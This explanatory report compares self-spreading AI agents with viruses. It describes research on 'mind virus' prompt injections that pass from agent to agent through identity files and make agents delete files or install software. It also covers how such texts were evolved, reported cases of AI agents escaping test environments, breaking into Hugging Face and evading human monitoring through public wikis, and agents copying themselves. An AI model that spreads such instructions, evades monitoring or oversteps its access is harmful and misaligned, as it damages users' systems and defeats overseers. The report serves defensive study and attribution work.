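A mind virus is text that relies entirely on the agents that read it to pass it on. It doesn't run as a program, whereas malware must, even when it uses a model already installed on its victim's computer. Mind viruses have spread in laboratory experiments, in one case through 20 agents in succession. But some models refused such texts almost every time, a short warning protected a model that usually accepted them, and a search of a large public network of agents found no clear case of a text spreading by itself.

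### Why reading can be enough

A language model receives its input as one long piece of text. When an agent checks its owner's email, the scaffold puts the owner's instructions and a stranger's message into the same input, with labels to separate them. Developers train models to follow the owner's instructions and treat the message only as information. This behavior is learned, so a cleverly written message can sometimes override it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

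*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) compares self-replicating prompts with older attacks that get a program to treat data as code. While an ordinary prompt leads a model to produce data, such as a summary, a self-replicating prompt leads it to produce another prompt, which can do the same to the next model.

An instruction from another agent stops having an effect when the session ends, unless the receiving agent writes it into a file. It is most likely to persist in an identity file, which the model reads in every session. According to *AgentWorm* (2026), the model tends to accept the contents of such a file without checking again whether they are legitimate.

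### The first experiments

Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and consult them when writing replies. If an assistant consulted an infected message, its model could copy that message into the reply, along with private information from other emails. Nobody had to click on anything. The researchers kept the worm in a laboratory and tested it on an application they had written.

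Cohen and colleagues later tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five messages generated in one configuration compromised a new assistant. At that rate, R is above 1 if an infected assistant writes more than five such messages before somebody removes the text, which is not many for an email assistant. The worm leaked private information to other people in the chain, but not necessarily to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs.

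*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) models the spread as an epidemic. In each round of the simulation, agents pair up at random, and one agent in each pair asks a question and shows the other an image from its memory. An infected agent that asks infects its partner with probability *β*, and each infected agent recovers with probability *γ* per round. Since an agent asks in half of the rounds on average, an infected agent at first infects *β*/2 others per round, for an average of 1/*γ* rounds. So R, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects early on, is *β*/(2*γ*), and the infection dies out if *β* is no more than 2*γ*.

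Agents recovered when newer images pushed the infected one out of memory. By a rough calculation, an agent with room for ten images would show the infected one to about ten others before losing it, compared with about two for an agent with room for two. Both numbers are above 1, and the smaller memory slowed the infection but didn't stop it. In one version of the test, 54% of agents with the smaller memory were giving the harmful output after 16 rounds, compared with 78% of those with the larger one.

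In the largest run, the infection spread from 1,024 agents to almost all of a million within 32 rounds. The researchers started with that many infected agents to save computing power. Their formula implies that starting with one would take about 14 more rounds, so the shortcut matters little.

More importantly, the infection was an image the researchers had altered to manipulate the particular model the agents ran. They also tried text urging agents to spread harmful content, but it infected none of them.

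### Six coding agents

By 2026, text alone could be enough to pass instructions from one agent to another. In *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 study by Papadopoulos, Shah, Zimmerman and Lindsey, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. The agent that started with the infectious text could only send messages, while the other five had ordinary programming tools and memory files.

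At the end, the researchers told those five agents that their memories were about to be wiped and gave them one last turn to write down what mattered to them. Another model scored each memory file from 0 to 3 for how far the agent had adopted the idea. Only a 3 counted as an infection, and an agent that merely noted what it had heard would score lower.

Some of the ideas were mostly harmless, such as concern for whales or for the welfare of AI systems. Others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans or the dominance of one country.

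The researchers found effective texts through a simple form of artificial selection. They gave a starting set to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and asked it to write variations. Claude models had refused to do this. The researchers tried each variation four times, scored it by how well the idea took hold in the other agents, and used the scores to guide the next generation, typically for nine generations. They deducted points from near-copies of better texts, which preserved some variety.

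The harmless ideas spread more widely than the harmful ones. The AI supremacy text infected agents that ran Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, but none that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The AI welfare text infected agents that ran any of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents didn't write the idea into memory, apparently because they weren't capable enough.

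Infection could change what agents did. Agents with the whale text wrote software for interpreting whale calls. Some Gemini agents with the AI supremacy text abandoned their work, wrote manifestos, and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not converted. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent probed the cloud system it was running on.

But most of the spread came directly from the first agent. When the researchers let that agent contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, the ideas usually spread no further. So this experiment gave little evidence that newly infected agents would infect others.

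### Chains of agents

A second experiment tested this. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns. The researchers then erased the infected agents' working memory, leaving only their files, and sent them to meet new clean agents. The researchers call each passage to a new agent a hop.

Some texts from the coding project could not infect the first clean agent in this setting. Others lasted ten hops but lost most of their ideology. The researchers therefore selected new texts on two-hop chains. They kept the best three texts of each generation, and Kimi read transcripts of the meetings before writing three variations of each text. A text qualified if it then survived five hops.

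This time, some of the texts were written to make agents take an action rather than adopt a belief. The four actions were leaving an advertisement in a file, secretly labeling the user's code, deleting the user's files, and installing software from an unknown source. For each action, the researchers found a version of the text that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Texts that spread successfully usually asked the reader to copy them word for word. Without such a request, each agent reworded the message, and it gradually became blander. For example, a text about American dominance turned into a note about the computers the agents were running on. *AgentWorm* likewise found that rewording degraded the message and limited how far it could spread.

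All four action texts also survived chains of 20 hops. This is weak evidence of how well they spread, because the researchers ran 20 meetings at every hop and needed only one success to continue. A text that infected only one agent in five would still have about a four in five chance of reaching the end. The infection rates, which are better evidence, dropped slightly at the second hop of the shorter chains and then stayed roughly constant. By the end of the 20-hop chains, some copies of two of the texts had changed in ways that made them spread better than the originals.

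Many of the selected texts had an odd style, full of references to resonance, consciousness and science-fiction networks, much like the Spiral Personas that Lopez described. Kimi used most of these themes about as often in its first drafts as in the texts that survived selection, so the style seems to come mainly from what models associate with spreading ideas. This makes shared language weak evidence that one text descends from another. Removing the themes still tended to weaken the harmful ideologies, though some texts spread well without them.

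### Contacts, adoption and time

For a text, R is roughly the product of three numbers: how many clean agents an infected agent meets per session, the chance of infecting each one, and how many sessions pass before somebody clears the text from the infected agent's files. *Mind Viruses* measured the chance of infection, which depended heavily on which file held the text.

| | Text in the identity file | Text in another file |
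|---|---|---|
| Share of infected agents | 88% | 12% |
| Infected the next agent | 55% | 17% |
| Failed because the infected agent didn't spread it | 23% | 68% |
| Failed because the next agent didn't accept it | 22% | 14% |
| Meetings needed for R above 1 | 2 | 6 |

For the text to keep spreading, an agent that meets one clean agent per session would need to keep it in its identity file for two sessions. If the agent's owner restored the original file after every session, R would be 0.55 and the text would die out. Agents that kept the text elsewhere mostly failed to pass it on because they started their next session without it in their prompt and never mentioned it to anyone.

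These rates are probably higher than they would be under ordinary conditions. The agents started with little to do and an automatic connection to another agent, and they could rewrite their own identity files. Agents in ordinary use may exchange only a message or two, and some cannot edit their main instructions.

In the tests, agents that had programming tasks spread the texts less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot. Agents with an empty identity file were more susceptible than those with OpenClaw's default one. A strong personality did not reliably protect agents. One agent playing a pirate replied in pirate dialect but still accepted the installation text.

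### Host range and refusal

Like biological viruses, these texts had a limited range of hosts. The researchers selected most of the action texts by testing them on Haiku, which was harder to persuade than Gemini 3 Flash, and those texts usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash as well. None of the harmful ideologies spread among Haiku agents in the chains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant unless its identity file was empty.

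General ability did not reliably predict resistance. GPT-5.4 was immune to the AI supremacy text but about as susceptible as Haiku to the action texts. (Anthropic employs two of the study's authors and the other two were in its fellows program, so it would be useful for outsiders to confirm that an Anthropic model was the most resistant.)

It is therefore dangerous for agents to all run the same model, just as it was dangerous for the servers that Code Red infected to run the same software, but mixing models does not always stop an infection. In one test in *Agent Smith*, half the agents ran a second model, and the image still infected nearly all of them because Gu and colleagues had designed it to work on both models.

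The comparison is weaker on how hosts resist, because an agent can read the text and object to its purpose, which a cell can't do with a virus. In some trials, Sonnet started with the text already in its identity file, but it refused to follow the text, removed it, and warned the other agent. Some agents agreed to the installation text but inspected the software before running it.

A biological virus that does serious harm may spread less because its host dies or stays in bed, whereas a harmful text can fail before it has done anything, because the agent disapproves of it. However, the agent judges the harm by how the text describes it. Haiku rejected every argument for AI supremacy but accepted a text whose instructions deleted a user's files, because the text presented the deletion as routine tidying.

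### A warning that works like a vaccine

The researchers also added a paragraph to the default identity file, warning that some agents carried "mind viruses" and telling the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. Although nobody had refined the wording, none of the action texts spread among agents with this warning. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its files, whereas a person immune to influenza cannot cure someone else by talking to them.

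The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by running 15 more generations of selection against it, and Kimi could read how each attempt had failed. None of the more than 150 texts got past one hop. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but then refused to pass the request on.

A vaccine usually prepares the body for a particular virus or a group of related ones. This warning could cover all the texts because it told agents to look for clear instructions to spread, and texts without them soon stopped spreading. If agents mix at random and R is 2, warning just over half of them would be enough to stop the spread.

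There are reasons not to rely too much on the warning. The selection test used only Haiku and a method that tends to produce explicit requests. The warning is also just more text for the model to weigh. An attacker could combine the infectious text with a technique for making a model ignore its instructions, or find text that changes an agent's behavior without openly asking for anything. The researchers acknowledge both attacks but think defenders currently have the advantage, since they could adjust the warning in response.

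### What happened on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook could read posts from strangers and write their own, so the site offered a test outside the laboratory of whether instructions spread between agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, while *Mind Viruses* reports that tens of thousands were interacting at the site's peak. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Meta had bought Moltbook.

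The mind virus study looked for signs of infection in 1.4 million posts from before 19 March 2026. It removed a spam campaign that made up about half of the posts, searched the rest for suspicious phrases, and used Sonnet to judge the results. This left about 2,000 apparent attempts at infection by around 400 accounts. It then looked for later posts that repeated the same links or wording.

Several groups of posts looked like outbreaks at first. In the largest, the text told agents to post in a particular forum and to include the same request in all their future posts. Seven accounts posting at matching regular intervals wrote most of the messages. A few other agents did as the text asked, but there was no sign that they led others to do the same, and activity soon died out when the seven stopped. Activity around a mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main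 promoter slowed down, but the religion was also popular with people, who may have told their agents to join.

It is hard to tell which Moltbook posts agents decided to make on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in the loop. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people wrote the files that shaped the agents' behavior, and that some people ran spam and prompt-injection campaigns after getting around the site's check for agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) also cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A burst of similar posts could come from one person with many accounts, in which case counting each post as an infection would greatly overstate R.

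The failure to spread seems to be due to a low chance of adoption, since lack of contact does not explain it. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) describes earlier research in which nearly all active agents became connected within a day, though they mostly broadcast and seldom replied to one another. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook and selected texts for it, some posts infected a first agent, but no agent's own post then infected a second. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and they mixed the text with other things they had read.

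The researchers had some success only when they added an ordinary computer program that rewrote the agent's identity file for it. This version got through one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4. It did not work with Haiku.

So Moltbook is good evidence that crude requests to copy a message did not cause an epidemic among the agents of early 2026. It is weaker evidence about subtler texts, which a search for suspicious phrases could miss, or about agents that exchange private messages. Moltbook also gave an attacker little reason to use a mind virus, because any post could reach any agent and flooding the site was easier. A company's internal agents could be a more attractive target for one, because an outsider might be able to contact only one agent and would need it to pass the text to others with more access.

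## Why might it be hard to find where an agent came from and who is responsible?

When an agent causes trouble, attribution means finding out where that copy came from, who made or launched it, and who is responsible for what it did. Investigators can answer one of these questions without the others. For example, in 1978, the year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. Tests matched the virus to a strain that a laboratory in her building was studying, which settled where it came from, but how it reached her is still in dispute. Prosecutors charged the university with breaking safety law, and the court acquitted it.

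### How biologists trace a virus

Viruses make copying errors as they replicate, and their descendants inherit those errors. Suppose samples from patients B and C share a change that the sample from patient A lacks. The viruses in B and C then probably share a more recent ancestor with each other than with the virus in A. Repeating this comparison across many samples produces a family tree.

Errors also build up at a fairly steady rate, so the number of differences between two copies gives a rough date for their common ancestor. The virus that causes COVID-19 gains roughly two errors a month along each line of descent, so two people who caught it within days of each other may carry identical copies, in which case the tree can't show who infected whom.

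An absence of errors can also be informative. An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950. A virus spreading among people would have changed much more in that time, so most researchers think this one had been in a freezer. Nobody has established who stored it, or whether it got out through an accident or a vaccine trial.

Biologists check whether somebody engineered a virus by looking for leftover material from standard laboratory kits and for joins between genes that would be unlikely to form naturally. These marks are good evidence of engineering, but their absence is much weaker evidence against it, because some methods leave none.

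### How investigators trace malware

Malware contains few copying errors for investigators to count, so they rely on code, infrastructure and motive. Programmers reuse their own code and leave traces of their language and working hours. Investigators can also look for whoever registered the domain names and rented the servers. The choice of target suggests who stood to gain.

All of this evidence can mislead. The attackers who disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics made their malware resemble the work of a North Korean group, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, in which investigators reduce their uncertainty about how an attack worked, what the attackers were doing overall, and who was behind it and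 why. Technical evidence is most useful for showing how the attack worked. Naming a culprit also takes judgment, and the result depends on how much effort a government thinks the case is worth.

Sometimes the effort fails. Researchers described Slammer's spread in detail within months, but nobody has publicly identified its author.

### What an agent's files reveal

An agent's code is little help in identifying who launched it, because many agents share the same public parts. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the OpenClaw code had 51,000 forks in March 2026, which are separate copies people made to use or change it. Finding OpenClaw or a popular open-weight model on a machine therefore does little to narrow the search.

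An agent's identity files reveal more. Two identical sets don't show which came first, but a copy of BobClaw that still had its notes on its user would be a good clue to Alice. Unlike a biological virus, an agent can also carry dated notes in its memory files. If two agents' notes agree until 3 March and differ after that, the agents probably separated around that date.

But BobClaw could rewrite its files in minutes or delete every mention of Alice, whereas a virus can't decide to remove the signs of its ancestry. eggsyntax also points out that agents can split and combine freely. An agent that took half its memories from one agent and half from another would have two parents, so the usual family tree, which gives each member one parent, couldn't represent it.

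### What accounts and logs reveal

An agent that rents a server and access to a model leaves records that no virus leaves. The hosting company knows which account rented the server, and a bank or card company may know who paid. The model provider receives the agent's identity files. If the provider kept its logs, it could find the agent's copies by searching for the same text in other accounts.

These records lead to an account, but if the agent stole it, the account's owner is a victim, not the culprit. A cryptocurrency payment leads to a wallet, and connecting the wallet to a person takes further work.

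An agent that carries its own weights leaves no logs with a model provider. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the chain from Canada to India used machines from three hosting companies. Palisade's researchers had rented all of them, so tracing the chain would have been easy. If the machines had belonged to strangers, an investigator would have needed help from people in four countries.

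### Three incidents from 2026

OpenAI's agents were responsible for at least three incidents in 2026 that allow a rough test of how long attribution takes.

| | What the agents did | Who noticed first outside OpenAI | When OpenAI knew | When the affected party or the public knew whose agents they were | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broke into its systems, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | 20 July | 20–21 July | 9 days |
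| Australian Medicare portal | Got into the portal, 18 June | Apparently nobody | August | 10 September | 84 days |
| DseWiki | Used the site as a message board, from 24 May | A moderator, on 2 June | Weeks before September | 4–5 September | 104 days |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, agents running those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system, probably built on a scaffold for security research. The company did not know which model the agents used, but suggested it was either a provider's model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight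 model with no restrictions. The agents were actually running an unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol, both with safeguards that OpenAI had reduced for the test.

OpenAI didn't know at first that its agents were responsible either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal alert on 19 July led staff to examine what their agents had been doing. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI machine and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's own investigation.

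So the two companies identified the source by comparing private records. Hugging Face might have identified it alone, since it had the machine name, but some of its evidence led to bystanders whose machine and account the agents had used. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered some of the agents' logs from the bystanders' machine and used them to reconstruct the attack.

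It was harder to tell which agent had done what because OpenAI had given many agents the same login for an internal service. Agents also shared techniques on an improvised message board, and agents in separate tests repeated those techniques. On 19 July, agents running a different model reused material that earlier agents had left behind. A biologist who grouped these agents by behavior would have put different models in the same family.

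DseWiki is a little-used German site for programmers. OpenAI's agents used it to trade answers to timed tests and tips for avoiding human monitoring. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first posts there to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Their activity stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return in early July.

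Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August, while looking for signs of unauthorized agents. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* lists the evidence that led them to OpenAI:

- About half of the account names seemed to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, including somebody who wants to embarrass the company.
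- Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. So do a great many other customers.
- OpenAI employees had visited the site. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems connected to OpenAI.

The visits are the best of the three clues, because an impostor would have had trouble arranging them. Together the clues made a strong circumstantial case, but only OpenAI could confirm it. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) dates the confirmation to 5 September, the day after the researchers published their findings.

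Other researchers have since found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a volunteer traced some of them through the agents' odd names and reused phrases. Biologists use shared mutations in a similar way to build a virus's family tree, but shared phrases are weaker evidence because language models tend to produce similar phrases independently. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers attribute 12 further sites to a different group of agents from the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web, while the Hugging Face agents had to break out first.

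In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Australia's public health insurance system on 18 June. OpenAI knew by August and told the government on 10 September. The government found out from an email, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Without that email, the government might never have known there was an intrusion to trace.

### Why two of the cases took so long

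Much of the delay occurred because OpenAI didn't notice what its agents were doing or didn't tell anyone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs before the intrusion. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the same type of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the DseWiki case for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and it has promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

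Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

Outsiders can do little to check a company's logs without its cooperation. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the terms, and the review covered roughly the week of the intrusion. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that investigators who depend on a company for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it. He wanted dozens of independent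 people to investigate, with as much time and access as they needed.

All three cases were comparatively easy because the agents came from a known laboratory that kept logs, could recognize its own machines and eventually admitted responsibility. Even so, some questions about its agents remain open. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said on 5 October that agents it "believes" OpenAI operated had edited its wikis without approval, and that their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. If a private person launched an agent on an open-weight model, there might be no company with logs to compare.

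### What "rogue" leaves out

Some critics say that the usual language about these incidents hides the people involved. In Gulf News, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with very lax security, and that they communicated because their training rewarded it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, calls the Hugging Face hack negligence rather than an AI going rogue. He sits on an OpenAI advisory council, so it is hard to dismiss him as hostile to the company.

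OpenAI's own report supports much of this. According to the report, OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and for working with other agents. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins with the statement that "OpenAI models circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". An equally accurate account could begin with OpenAI reducing the safeguards and restarting the tests.

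Misra's "exactly" goes too far if it means that OpenAI wanted this result. OpenAI calls the behavior unintended, and nobody has produced evidence that any employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But a company can be negligent without wanting or expecting the harm, for example by training or containing a model badly.

The word "rogue" misleadingly suggests that an agent has a will of its own, while "virus" can make it sound like a natural hazard that nobody caused. But comparing an agent to a virus can still leave room for human responsibility. When Janet Parker died, investigators questioned how the laboratory had handled its smallpox, and prosecutors took the university to court.

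How a court would treat OpenAI is less clear. Schneier asks why the US government has not charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and how its case differs from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. A jury convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, in 1990. He argued that he had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court held that intending to access computers without permission was enough. A commenter on Schneier's post thinks that OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the law was not written for. A civil court may address the question first, since Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law.

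### Copies that nobody operates

The critics' argument is strong when a company built the agent, ran it and owned the computers it started on, but it is harder to apply to later copies of an agent that spreads. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes cases in which no human controls the agent any more, because its owner has stopped paying attention or it has moved to a service that nobody supervises.

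Suppose Alice's BobClaw makes copies of itself, the copies move to stolen accounts, and a copy five generations later defrauds somebody. No one is operating that copy. The owner of its account is another victim, and the model provider may never have noticed it. Alice started the first agent, perhaps carelessly, and a court might hold her partly responsible. But to find her, an investigator would have to trace the copy back through five generations of agents, which may have rewritten their files several times.

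Someone may still be responsible for an agent that nobody operates, but investigators have to trace the agent's ancestry to find out who, and that is where the evidence is likely to be poorest. In the OpenAI cases, they could skip that step because they could identify the company directly from its own machines and logs.

### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier along with information that others could look up. An investigator could then find out whom to contact after an incident, and a website could recognize an agent that had misbehaved before.

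Parts of this already exist. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, an automated program signs each request to a website with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key that the operator has published, so other programs can't simply use the operator's name. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a group working on the proposal, and OpenAI has signed requests from its ChatGPT agent in a similar way since 2025. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on agent identity for comment, an early stage in writing a standard. Registering agents is not enough by itself, since hardly any of the agents in the ERC-8004 registry turned out to be genuine.

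Signatures would probably have helped at DseWiki. Willison infers that the agents' web traffic went through a system that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have signed every request there. A moderator with software that checked signatures could have known on 2 June whom to complain to. Many of the agents put OpenAI's name in their usernames, but without a signature nobody could verify that they came from OpenAI.

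Signatures would have helped less at Hugging Face, because the agents reached the company through someone else's machine. A separate login for each agent, which is a simple identifier, would at least have made OpenAI's own logs easier to read. On 5 July, OpenAI began removing the shared login from new work.

An identifier is also reliable only if its key is kept secure. While Moltbook's credentials were exposed, anyone could "pretend to be another agent", according to the security researcher Ian Ahl in iAfrica. An agent that stole an honest company's signing key could similarly impersonate that company, and the signature would lead investigators to the wrong party.

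Someone who launches an agent to do harm has no reason to sign its requests. Websites could refuse unsigned requests, but this would also block ordinary visitors and older software, unless people had to identify themselves as well.

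## Do AI agents mutate and evolve as viruses do?

The copying errors that help biologists trace a virus also allow it to evolve. AI agents change too, probably much faster, but usually through deliberate edits by a person or the agent itself. In laboratory tests, text that agents pass to one another has already changed in ways that help it spread. It is much less clear that whole agents would evolve, because people still control the copying of almost all of them.

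### Conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, offspring must inherit some of the variation, and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. When all three hold, the variants that reproduce best become more common, whatever they are made of.

| | Do copies vary? | Do they inherit changes? | Do some variants leave more copies? |
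|---|---|---|---|
| Virus genome | Yes, through copying errors | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | Only if somebody retrains or compresses the model | Yes, if the weights come from the parent | Little evidence |
| Identity files | Yes, agents edit them constantly | Yes | Probably, but there is little evidence |
| Text passed between agents | Yes, agents reword it | Partly, and best when the text asks for an exact copy | Yes, in laboratory tests |

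A model's weights don't change while an agent uses them. Each machine in Palisade's chain from Canada to India received the same Qwen model, so selection had no differences in the weights to act on. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could also download its weights again from a public site. The new copy would have the publisher's version, without any changes its parent had made.

Further training can change an agent's weights. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, an "Awakened" persona that began as a prompt helped produce training material for its successor, and the character ended up partly in the weights of GPT-4o. An agent that could pay for training might do the same without researchers, but this is a slow and expensive way to change.

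Identity files easily meet the first two conditions. If BobClaw adds a note about a cheap hosting company and then copies itself, the copy starts with the note. *Personality Self-Replicators* counts any such change as a mutation, even a line added to the agent's history. The third condition is harder to check because doing so requires a population of agents that copy themselves. The Spore.fun agents come closest, but their survival depended partly on demand for their tokens.

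There is better evidence of evolution, on a very small scale, in the text that agents pass on. In the 20-hop chains in *Mind Viruses*, some copies of two texts spread better than the originals, although no person had edited them.

### Blind errors and deliberate edits

Viral mutations happen whether or not they will help the virus. Most mutations that change how a virus works make it worse, since there are many more ways to break a working protein than to improve it. Viruses adapt anyway because they make so many copies. One infected person can carry billions of particles, and if one of them has a useful change, its descendants may take over.

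An agent can deliberately make a single edit to solve a particular problem. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* illustrates this with a hypothetical freelance programming agent, Agent A. Its creator gives it $50 and tells it to start a copy whenever its balance passes $150. The copy gets $50 and everything Agent A has learned. Agent A's first job pays $40 and costs $30 in inference. It notices that it keeps retrying repairs that have already failed, so it tells its copy, Agent B, to keep a log of them. Agent B then fixes its first bug with half the tokens.

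On the essay's numbers, a note like this could matter a lot. At a profit of $10 a job, a new agent needs 11 jobs to get from $50 to above $150. If the note halved the inference bill for whole jobs, the profit would be $25 and a new agent would need only 5. Agents with the note would soon outnumber those without it. (The essay's story moves faster than its own figures allow, since Agent A has $200 after "a few jobs".)

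Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. According to a release about their work from HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Animals mostly can't pass on acquired traits through their genes, so a blacksmith's children are not born with stronger arms. Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

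Agents could also combine what they have learned. When two influenza strains infect the same cell, their offspring can inherit whole genes from both, and the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 began with strains formed this way. The viruses mix genes at random, whereas an agent could read another agent's notes and take only what looked useful. eggsyntax expects no sharp boundaries between species of agents.

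In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas expects less mixing. He thinks a strong sense of identity helps personas spread, and that personas specialized for one route would gain little by borrowing from others. This argument is more convincing for a persona's character than for a note about cheap hosting, which any agent could use without changing its character.

### The inclination to copy

eggsyntax describes two processes that could work at once. Each agent tries to get past whatever obstacles it meets, and the agents that spread best leave the most descendants. Over time the population should become better at spreading, within the limits of the models it runs on, and also more inclined to spread.

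An agent's inclination to copy itself may matter more than its ability to do so. If one agent in a thousand has a stray line in its memory file about always keeping a spare copy running, and acts on it, each copy inherits the line and does the same. The other 999 agents may be just as capable, but they leave no copies, so every agent in the next generation descends from the one with the line. This selection doesn't require a rare improvement or a clever plan, so it is perhaps the best reason to expect evolution if agents ever begin to copy themselves unsupervised.

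### Why lineages may fail

An agent can have a reason for an edit and still make a bad one. In the freelance story, Agent G bids on more complex jobs, can't do them and runs out of money. Less obvious mistakes could last longer. An agent that wins two jobs after lowering its prices can't tell whether the lower prices or luck made the difference. If it concludes that the lower prices helped, its copies inherit that conclusion whether or not it's right.

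Inherited notes also cost money, because the model has to read them. A kilobyte of English is roughly 250 tokens. If each generation added a kilobyte to the files in its prompt, then after 100 generations every step would use about 25,000 extra tokens, a 50% increase for an agent that uses 50,000 tokens a step. Agents could shorten the notes, but many of the infectious texts lost their content through rewording.

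Even a good edit can disappear by chance, since it starts in a single agent. If each agent with the edit leaves 1.2 successful copies on average, the edit has about a five in six chance of dying out before it spreads. The same calculation gives a virus with an R of 2 an even chance of dying out.

Biological parasites adapt to their hosts over long periods, but companies update or withdraw AI models within months. Douglas thinks this turnover might favor patterns that can survive in almost any model, or might just mean that many lineages go extinct.

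A rough calculation suggests that small improvements would often spread too slowly. A variant that begins as one agent in a thousand and leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals would need about 72 generations to reach half the population. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator on cheap devices to double over days, so two days per generation is a reasonable guess. At that rate, 72 generations would take nearly five months, and the model might have been withdrawn by then. However, a variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals would need only about 20 days. Also, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

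### Who controls reproduction?

Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares this to the difference between domesticated and feral animals. People breed dogs for traits they want, but feral dogs breed on their own, so their traits depend on which dogs survive and have puppies.

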